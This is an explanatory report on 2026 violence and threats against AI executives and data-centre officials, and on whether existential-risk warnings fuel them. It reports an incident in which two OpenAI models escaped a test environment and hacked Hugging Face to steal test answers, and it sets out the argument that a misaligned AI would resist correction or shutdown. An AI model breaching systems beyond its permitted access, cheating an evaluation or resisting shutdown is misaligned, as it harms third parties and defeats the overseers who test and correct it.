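# Violence and threats in the AI policy debate: the case against existential-risk rhetoric and how advocates answer it

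## What is the dispute about, and who takes part in it?

Threats and attacks against people who build artificial intelligence, and against officials who approve its data centres, became a public controversy in 2026. The best-known case is the April 2026 firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Some critics say that campaigners who warn of human extinction encourage such acts. The campaigners condemn the violence and deny that their warnings lead to it. The dispute grew out of an older one over whether AI poses an *existential risk* (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) and whether governments should slow or stop its development.

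Criticism here means speech or writing against a company, person or technology, however harsh. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent law-breaking as protest, such as blocking an office door. A threat is a statement that the speaker intends to harm someone. An attack is the use of force against people or property. Outsiders easily confuse these. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that groups that want regulation or a pause differ clearly from groups that want to destroy technology by violence.

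### The argument about extinction

People who warn of existential risk from AI argue that humans could permanently lose control of an AI system and might not survive. In their account, AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at almost every mental task, but nobody can yet reliably choose, or check, what goals such a system ends up pursuing. Its behaviour comes from an automated training process, which adjusts a vast set of numbers until the system performs well, rather than from instructions that engineers write line by line. If the system pursued the wrong goals and could out-plan its makers, they argue, it would have a reason to stop them from correcting it or switching it off, since either would keep it from those goals.

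Two technical terms recur in the debate, and Nolan (2026) defines both in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *Misalignment* is a divergence between what developers intended and what a system does, which may show only once the system has more autonomy or capability. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems take over designing and training their successors, so that each generation might build the next faster than people could. This makes misalignment more dangerous because it leaves people less time to notice and repair a fault.

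People in the debate now routinely cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Nolan recounts that two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a group of AI agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. The incident is good evidence that current systems can attack targets nobody told them to attack, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which would take far greater capability and the failure of many safeguards.

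Some people reject the argument because they think the danger is exaggerated. David Sacks, who helps lead President Donald Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Others accept that the danger is real but deny that it is fixed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds depend on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and that good choices can make the risks very small. Still others worry more about the companies than about the machines. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) sees the problem as a handful of unregulated firms racing for market share and investors' money.

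### What the participants want

Sacks, at the permissive end of the dispute, wants no new approval process. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down by themselves, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He thinks market pressure and product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, would discipline them well enough.

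Amodei wants binding rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. His November outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the whole industry. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block a training run or a release, a power much like licensing. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

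Amodei calls this "pacing" and distinguishes it from a pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He opposes a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that safe development is possible.

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 paper, goes a step further and proposes a conditional pause. Its treaty would let development continue by default and stop it if the risks became unacceptable. According to the summary *New AI safety treaty paper out*, states would agree on a computing-power threshold above which regulation applies. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models above the threshold and of their developers' security and management, and could halt development. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China took part.

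PauseAI, a campaign group, argues that nobody should train more powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI (2024) proposed setting the limit at GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Every leading model of 2026 is far more powerful than that, so the same limit today would rule out all work at the frontier. The group says individual countries, above all the United States, could act immediately. But it concedes that no country or company will give up a competitive advantage for long while others continue, so it asks for a global pause.

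The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has drafted the most detailed plan for a halt. David Abecassis, writing for its technical governance team, describes a model international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on MIRI's work, Scher (2025) proposed an international body to monitor development and enforce the ban, with arms control as the precedent. Scher acknowledged that verification would be hard, particularly telling benign AI work from dangerous work. A public statement of October 2025 called for a narrower ban, covering only *superintelligence*, or AI far more capable than people, until there was both broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and strong public support for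 it.

Amodei and MIRI disagree mainly about how much extra time would help. Amodei thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI's researchers think it would be extremely reckless to build AI more intelligent than all humans with anything like the present level of understanding. If they are right, waiting 60 to 90 days between models would change little. On Amodei's view, however, a worldwide halt would give up or delay enormous benefits to avoid a danger that careful work could have contained.

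### The campaigners

*Pause advocacy*, meaning campaigning for a law or treaty to halt or slow the most capable AI systems, took its present form in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it. The letter, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. In 2026 Amodei said that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

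The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. It held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman describes it as a global grassroots movement with local chapters and names the Future of Life Institute as its largest single funder. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* gives the group's mission as building a worldwide constituency large enough to give politicians the will to impose a pause.

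PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI. Its founder and director, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on animal welfare. In her Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, she describes the organisation's work as public education, lobbying and local organising for an international treaty. PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, according to the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Some of the discussion there was about how harshly campaigners should condemn people who advance AI, which bears directly on the charge against the whole movement.

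Two former PauseAI participants started Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI rejects. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI is based in San Francisco and protests at the headquarters of the leading AI companies, especially OpenAI's. It says it is committed to nonviolence, and it removed both founders in 2025.

MIRI works mostly through research and publishing. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. He and Nate Soares set out that view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hostile writers call people with such views "doomers".

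Warnings of extinction also come from inside the AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a research lead at Anthropic, then wrote publicly, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes both remarks. Anyone who blames such language for violence therefore has to explain why protest groups are to blame and the companies are not.

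### Their critics

Accelerationists believe that AI should advance as fast as possible and that slowing it causes harm, for example by delaying cures for disease. They oppose pause advocacy on principle. Other critics care less about the speed of AI than about who profits from alarm about existential risk.

Their main charge is *regulatory capture*, in which established companies frighten the public into demanding rules that cost so much to obey that new competitors cannot enter the market. After Coxon's resignation, the researcher Parker Thayer called the affair the start of a well-funded public relations operation. Ough reports that Thayer pointed out that accounts belonging to people worried about extinction had spread Coxon's posts in the first minutes, and that two major funders of AI safety work, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are investors in Anthropic. Musk agreed and spoke of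 a "psy op". Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

The financial ties are real, but they do not show whether the warnings are true, and they explain some demands better than others. A rich company might well benefit from a costly testing regime, but the kind of treaty MIRI and PauseAI want would shut down its main line of work.

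Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, makes a different accusation, which is central to the controversy over violence. She told Goldman that young, anxious followers in search of a purpose "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric" even when nobody calls for violence. Her claim is about the effect on listeners, so it could hold whether or not the warnings are sincere or true.

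The camps overlap. Musk, for example, signed the 2023 letter and owns a frontier AI company. In September 2026 he spoke of a "psy op", and within days he welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

### The pause debate in late 2026

For three years after the 2023 letter, calls for a slowdown came mostly from outside the industry. Then, on 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated means of pausing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code.

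On 28 July employees of the leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version has 1,171 signatures, and Nolan counted more than 1,200 a day later. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, because a company that slows down alone falls behind less cautious rivals.

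In a joint statement in September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety urged the companies to coordinate the pace of AI development, which they called probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published his own call to slow down. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. Sacks replied that the companies should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

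President Trump at first took the sceptics' side, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported on 14 September. His position then softened. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary self-policing accord at the White House, and in early October the president announced a task force on superintelligence. In November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", Reuters reported, so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", which ruled out the kind of law that Amodei was about to propose.

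Amodei published that proposal, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 30 November. That day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, unlike makers of small, specialised models. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement.

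Some members of Congress have gone beyond anything the companies asked for. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans favoured safety guardrails for AI, a much looser idea than a pause. In an interview with Popli on 7 December, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres (*Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

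## What attacks and threats have there been?

The controversy over violence rests on a few incidents, and four of the best known happened within ten days in April 2026. On 6 April someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. On 10 April a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. Gunfire followed near the house on 12 April, and on 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to die. The firebombing is the only one of the four for which the authorities have published evidence that the suspect feared human extinction, although commentators often treat the events as one wave.

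### The attack of 10 April 2026

The most detailed public account is the sworn statement of an FBI special agent, Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*. Such a statement is meant only to persuade a judge that there is *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime. The agent chooses the facts for that purpose, without input from the defence.

According to Villalobos, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco and went to two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. At about 3:37 a.m. he allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail, which set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and then ran away. Nobody reported an injury. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone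 inside. Police arrested him there and found him with incendiary devices. Villalobos concluded from camera footage of both scenes that the same man appeared in each.

Police also found a three-part document that Moreno-Gama had apparently written. In the first part, which was titled "Your Last Warning" and bore his name, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. He listed names and addresses of people he took to be chief executives and board members of AI companies, and of investors. In the second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", he discussed AI's danger to humanity. In the third, a letter to Altman, he wrote that if Altman lived, he should take it as a sign from the divine to redeem himself. On the day of the attack, Moreno-Gama emailed a similar version of the document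 to people at his former college.

The document ties the case to the argument about existential risk. If it is genuine, the suspect believed that AI threatened everyone and gave that belief its own section, alongside a call for further killings. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, he had written about AI's risk to humanity and came to San Francisco intending to kill Altman.

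The suspect's concerns may have gone beyond extinction. The Wall Street Journal reported that in online messages he had called for "Luigi-ing" technology chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with the murder of the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. Mangione's admirers saw that killing as revenge on a corporation, not as opposition to a technology. The suspect therefore seems to have combined a motive from the AI debate with an example of violence from the debate over corporate conduct.

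Two days after the firebombing, police responded to gunfire near Altman's house and made arrests. The gunfire should not be counted as violence against AI, because no motive related to AI has emerged and nothing connects it with Moreno-Gama, who was already in custody. Early commentary nonetheless described the two events as repeated attacks on Altman.

### The prosecution

Moreno-Gama faces a federal case and a separate one in California state court. The federal charges are attempted damage or destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. No gun was involved in the firearm charge, which applies because the federal statute counts an incendiary device as a firearm. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the property charge carries five to 20 years in prison and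 the firearm charge up to 10.

State prosecutors went further and charged him with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, according to ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). They also charged him with attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty to the attempted-murder and arson charges on 5 May, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

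Neither set of charges includes terrorism. Craig Missakian, the United States Attorney in San Francisco, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Federal law defines domestic terrorism partly by such aims but does not make it a separate crime with its own penalty. The label mainly affects how investigators work and how severe a sentence prosecutors seek. In the passages Villalobos describes, the suspect addresses companies and investors and makes no demands of any government. The evidence might therefore not meet Missakian's condition, and the question was still unresolved when he announced the charges.

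Diamond Ward, the suspect's public defender, called the case "a property crime at best" and said the suspect had been in "an acute mental health crisis", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a later hearing, Ward told the court that the suspect had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, two months before the attack, and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor complained that most of the text in a doctor's report had been blacked out, Courthouse News reported. Ward replied that the defence had handed over what it intended to use and did not have to provide more until 30 days before trial.

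By July, Ward was saying more specifically that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, a California procedure that suspends a prosecution while the defendant is treated and can end with the charges dismissed. The defence was not asking for it at that stage.

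His mental state matters to the verdict because attempted murder in California requires intent to kill. The document is strong evidence of that intent, since he wrote in it that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. The defence can point to the limited damage, a burnt gate, and argue that a psychotic man's statements about his purposes are unreliable. Proof of psychosis would not settle whether warnings about AI influenced him, because a severely ill person can still take the content of his fears from a public debate.

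On 8 July 2026, the judge in the state case set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, after Moreno-Gama asked for an extension. At a preliminary hearing, prosecutors must show enough evidence to justify a trial, but the judge does not decide guilt.

In the summer, it was also still unclear whether he had acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who they thought might be a co-conspirator. She had phoned his hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. The call is weak evidence of a plot, since a friend or relative who knew nothing of his plans could have made it. If she did help him, the usual description of him as isolated would need correcting.

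### His contact with campaign groups

Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, where the moderators warned him once. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned.

Both sides quickly cited these facts in arguing over who was to blame, but the facts support each side less than it would like. Anyone can join a public chat server, and his 34 messages there show a slight acquaintance, which is far less than a role in the organisation. Nothing in the federal complaint suggests that a campaigner encouraged, helped or even knew of the attack. But he sought out people who shared his fear, so the campaigns cannot dismiss him as someone who had never come across them.

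His question to Stop AI suggests that he was already thinking about violence when he asked it, and that he expected the group might forbid the subject. This is evidence against the idea that the forum gave him a plan. It doesn't show where he first came to believe in the danger. He could have come across the argument in a book, a news report, or statements by AI executives, several of whom have warned of extinction themselves.

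### Threats to people who work at AI companies

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of alleged threats by Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. The group had alerted the police and the company. It said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had talked about giving up nonviolence. The member feared that he would get a weapon and use it on people working towards superintelligence, but no attack followed.

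Kirchner's case bears more directly on the protest movement than Moreno-Gama's does, because Kirchner had helped found a campaign group and lead its protests. He had publicly promised nonviolence and, if his colleagues were right, had stopped believing in it. But the evidence is weaker in his case, because it consists mainly of what former allies said about him after a quarrel over money, and they reported a fear of what he might do. OpenAI and the police took the report seriously, as the lockdown shows, but they would have had to do so whether or not it was accurate.

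*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes records of an incident at Anthropic on 15 April. A man followed an employee through the company's security doors and showed a guard an envelope marked with the name of a senior executive. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. His words could have been a disguised threat, a sincere warning or a symptom of illness. The published details don't establish which, and they don't include any complaint about AI.

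In the same month, according to Ellis and colleagues, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. He called this a "punishment" for a theft he believed had taken place. The reporters also saw records of several other police responses to threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

One number has come to stand for the whole trend. Liferaft, a firm that monitors the internet for corporate security departments, found that threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) reports that the rise was faster than earlier trends had led the firm to expect. The figure is good reason to think that hostile talk increased. It is a poor measure of danger, for three reasons:

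- A sevenfold rise could mean going from ten threats to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000, and the reported figure comes without a starting number.
- The period includes the attack on Altman's home, and a widely publicised attack tends to produce a burst of violent comment, much of it from people who will never act.
- Liferaft counted threats to executives together with threats to data centres, so the total does not show how many came from people afraid of extinction.

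Liferaft also sells monitoring, and numbers like these create demand for it. An independent count would be stronger evidence, though Liferaft's may still be accurate.

Public hostility to AI companies has many sources. Il Post lists fears for jobs, the environment and social stability, and cites polls in which most Americans have a negative opinion of the companies. Their leaders are also political figures. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* says that Elon Musk and the heads of Apple and Nvidia accompanied President Trump to China in May 2026, and that Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have kept close ties with the president. Someone who threatens one of these men may be angry about layoffs, electricity prices, the president or existential risk from AI, and unless the person explains, the choice of target does not show which.

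### Violence over data centres

Data centres house the computers that run AI systems. Their opponents, often neighbours, object to a particular site's use of electricity and water, its noise, and the loss of land. People can hold all these objections while thinking that AI is harmless, or even that it does not work very well.

The gravest incident of this kind took place in Indianapolis on 6 April 2026, four days before the firebombing of Altman's home. Thirteen bullets struck the house of Ron Gibson, a member of the city-county council who had supported a data centre project. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, investigators reportedly found a note there that read "No Data Centers". Shots fired into an occupied neighbourhood could easily have killed someone, and in that respect the attack was at least as dangerous as the firebombing.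 The note points to a local planning dispute. Neither the note nor the rest of the published account mentions extinction, superintelligence or a pause.

Other officials and developers have received threats. Researchers at The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation in New York, had warned in November 2025 that violent talk about data centres was spreading online. By May 2026 they were seeing more direct threats against individuals who promote AI, and against policymakers and companies involved in new data centres. Most often, they saw threats to sabotage a planned or operating data centre. They attributed the hostility to worries about the economy, the environment and quality of life, and to a broader anger at corporations.

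These findings matter to the case against existential-risk rhetoric because they describe a large body of threatening talk with other causes. People would still have been fighting over power bills and water if nobody had warned about extinction. But opposition to data centres and opposition to superintelligence can overlap. Senator Slotkin has proposed pausing advanced models and data centres together, and an opponent of superintelligence might well target a data centre, since nobody can train a large model without one. No published evidence indicates that the person who shot at Gibson's house reasoned that way.

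### Earlier attacks on technologists

People attacked scientists and engineers in the name of stopping technology long before modern AI companies existed. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* traces this history in the United States and stresses that there has never been a single ideology behind *anti-technology extremism*, the use or endorsement of violence to stop a technology or punish those responsible for it.

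Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, is the best-known example. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs in the United States, killing three people and injuring 23. One of the dead owned a computer shop, and the computer scientist David Gelernter was badly wounded. In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop if a major newspaper printed his long essay *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and The Washington Post printed it. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

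Kaczynski's main complaint was that industrial technology destroys human freedom and dignity, and he wanted the entire industrial system to collapse. He also argued that people might come to depend so heavily on intelligent machines' decisions that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. This resembles some present-day warnings about loss of control, but his remedy was very different from that of pause advocates, who want a law or treaty covering one technology.

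Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (Individuals Tending towards the Wild), a Mexican group that drew on Kaczynski's ideas, came closer to acting on a fear of extinction. It sent bombs to Mexican academics in 2011. A parcel that exploded in August at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City injured two professors. The group claimed the attack and denounced nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It cited "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny machines copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. Scientists had discussed the scenario for years, mostly to explain why it was unlikely. The group already wanted to destroy civilisation and treated grey goo as another reason to hate it.

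In May 2012, two men shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of the Italian nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, in the leg outside his home in Genoa. A cell of the Informal Anarchist Federation claimed responsibility, and a court later convicted two members. The case shows that attacks on the heads of technology companies at or near their homes need not be motivated by any theory about AI.

Kaczynski, the Mexican group and the Italian anarchists all opposed much more than one invention, so they are uncertain guides to a person who likes modern life and fears only superintelligent machines. Their cases do show that violent people sometimes borrow arguments about catastrophe from scientific or policy debate, and that a few determined people can do great harm over many years.

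The so-called Zizians are harder to classify. They were a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, who had spent time among people worried about AI risk in the San Francisco Bay Area. Investigators have linked people in the group to the deaths of a Pennsylvania couple at the end of 2022 and of a California landlord and a US Border Patrol agent in January 2025. HSToday lists the group and the attack on Altman as sources of current concern about anti-technology extremism.

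The killings do not fit that label well. The couple were the parents of one of the circle's associates. The landlord had been in a long and violent dispute with tenants from the group, and prosecutors alleged that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying about it. The Border Patrol agent died in a shoot-out after a traffic stop. None of the victims worked on AI, and the suspects are not accused of trying to slow its development. The connection with AI is that several members of the group had once cared intensely about the subject, which raises a fair question about what happened to people in this milieu.

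### The recent incidents compared

The table covers the incidents of 2025 and 2026 that come up most often in the debate. "Evidence" refers to how well the published material supports the stated grievance, not to proof of guilt.

| Incident | Target | Stated grievance | Evidence | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lockdown, November 2025 | OpenAI staff | Development of superintelligence | Moderate: reports from former allies | Allegation |
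| Shots in Indianapolis, 6 April 2026 | Councillor Ron Gibson's home | A data centre | Fairly strong: a note, according to the Counter Extremism Project | Untried in the published account |
| Firebombing, 10 April 2026 | Altman's home, then OpenAI's offices | Extinction; hostility to AI executives | Strong: the document that Villalobos describes | Not-guilty plea to state charges; separate federal charges; preliminary hearing set for 19 August 2026 |
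| Gunfire, 12 April 2026 | Unclear | None known | None for an AI motive | Arrests; no known AI-related case |
| Man in Anthropic's lobby, 15 April 2026 | A senior executive | None reported | Weak: ambiguous words to a guard | No arrest |
| Job applicant's threat, April 2026 | Children of Anthropic staff | An alleged theft | Moderate: an online post, according to Ellis and colleagues | Allegation |

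Fear of superintelligence appears in two rows, and someone carried out an attack in only one of them. One attack refutes the claim that nobody would ever act violently on this fear, but it is far too little evidence to estimate how often people will. If such attacks occur independently at a steady average rate, and there was exactly one in a year, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, or from one attack in 40 years to more than five a year. With a second attack in the same year, the interval would still be very wide, from roughly 0.24 to 7.2.

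The same uncertainty applies to whether the incidents form a trend. The incidents that made April 2026 look like a sudden outbreak had different targets and, where anyone stated a grievance, different grievances. The Counter Extremism Project, which takes the threat seriously, grants that the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman do not by themselves establish a unified movement. Press attention also makes a trend harder to judge, because after the firebombing reporters went looking for threats against AI companies and found records that might otherwise have stayed in police files. Few people were asking how many similar records exist for banks, insurers or film studios.

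Violence against American officials, such as the shots at Gibson's home, is a wider problem than the dispute over AI. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found that a third of the attacks and plots with a specific kind of target were aimed at police or other emergency workers. About a fifth were aimed at public officials or public figures.

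We will learn more from what happens next than from what has happened so far. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. Imitation is one thing to watch for in such a comparison, since the document police found on Moreno-Gama contained names and an appeal for others to join him. Three months later, in mid-July, Ellis and colleagues described a surge of violent rhetoric and threats across the industry, but only one serious attempt at harm.

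## Who blamed whom after the April 2026 attack?

Within hours of the firebombing, Altman linked it to things people had been saying about AI, specifically in a magazine article. By the end of the weekend, a White House adviser had blamed people who warn that AI could cause extinction. They and their sympathisers soon responded by blaming the AI industry.

### Altman's post and the appeals for calm

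On Friday, 10 April, Altman published a post on his personal blog that included a photograph of his husband and their small child. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reproduces his explanation that he normally kept his family private but hoped the picture "might dissuade the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail at our house".

A few days earlier, The New Yorker had published a long investigation of Altman, based on more than a hundred interviews, in which many former colleagues said they distrusted him. Altman called the article "incendiary". He wrote that he had brushed aside a warning that it made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI, and that he now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". After a critic objected on X, he withdrew "incendiary" as "a bad word choice",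 according to Feiner, in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*. He was right to withdraw it, because no published evidence suggests that the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, was reacting to the article. Moreno-Gama had been posting against AI since the summer of 2024, according to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026).

The rest of the post was conciliatory. Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) quotes Altman's statement that the "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". His reason was that society was going through perhaps the largest change in its history. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted new policy to help people through "a difficult economic transition". He granted that much of the criticism of his industry came from sincere concern about very high stakes, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".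 In the passages that reporters quoted, he did not single out people who warn of extinction.

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, made a similar appeal when she spoke to the press on Monday 13 April. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), she asked the country to reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, and said that a man could have lost his life over "differences of opinion". She did not say whose rhetoric she meant, so her words apply to executives who predict disaster as well as to protesters. Longview Investigations quotes the suspect's lawyer, Diamond Ward, accusing the prosecutors of fear-mongering and of exploiting a young man's mental illness by "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder".

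### The charge against people who warn of extinction

On Sunday 12 April, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who was advising the White House on AI, wrote on X that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". He told them not to fall back on saying they had condemned violence, and added, "This is the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'". He was misquoting the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

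OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was more guarded. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports this as blaming "doomers" for the attack. But *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in the same interview Lehane also mocked the opposite extreme, people who promise a life of painting watercolours in beachside homes, and faulted his own industry for explaining the benefits of AI badly. David Sacks's phrase "the Doomer Industrial Complex" often appears in accounts of the affair, but he was explaining why consumers dislike AI, not discussing the attack.

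Investors went further than either man. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote, in The AI Daily Brief's paraphrase, that people who spread an apocalypse cult bear moral and legal responsibility for violence by their followers. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan called the firebombing, the Indianapolis shooting and the OpenAI lockdown "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". He argues that donors put more than $1 billion into advocacy about existential risk, and the groups that depend on this money have no reason to publish reassuring news. In his account, newspapers run the groups' predictions because alarming claims from credentialed people attract readers. Politicians then treat the predictions as a serious basis for policy, so respectable institutions have vouched for the idea by the time a troubled 20-year-old comes across it.

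Tan overreaches in places. The Indianapolis shooting had no known link to the argument about extinction. The flow of money also doesn't show that anyone is insincere, since people who expected a catastrophe would raise money to prevent it too. But his account of how the idea gained authority is plausible, and it doesn't depend on any campaigner wanting violence.

After reading the suspect's Discord posts, Nirit Weiss-Blatt concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. She told Goldman that Holly Elmore, in a 2024 documentary, urges activists to see how little time may remain before extinction. Weiss-Blatt granted that Elmore was "never advocating violence" but objected that she was "raising the stakes about doom". Weiss-Blatt thinks such talk can drive a young and anxious follower to extreme action.

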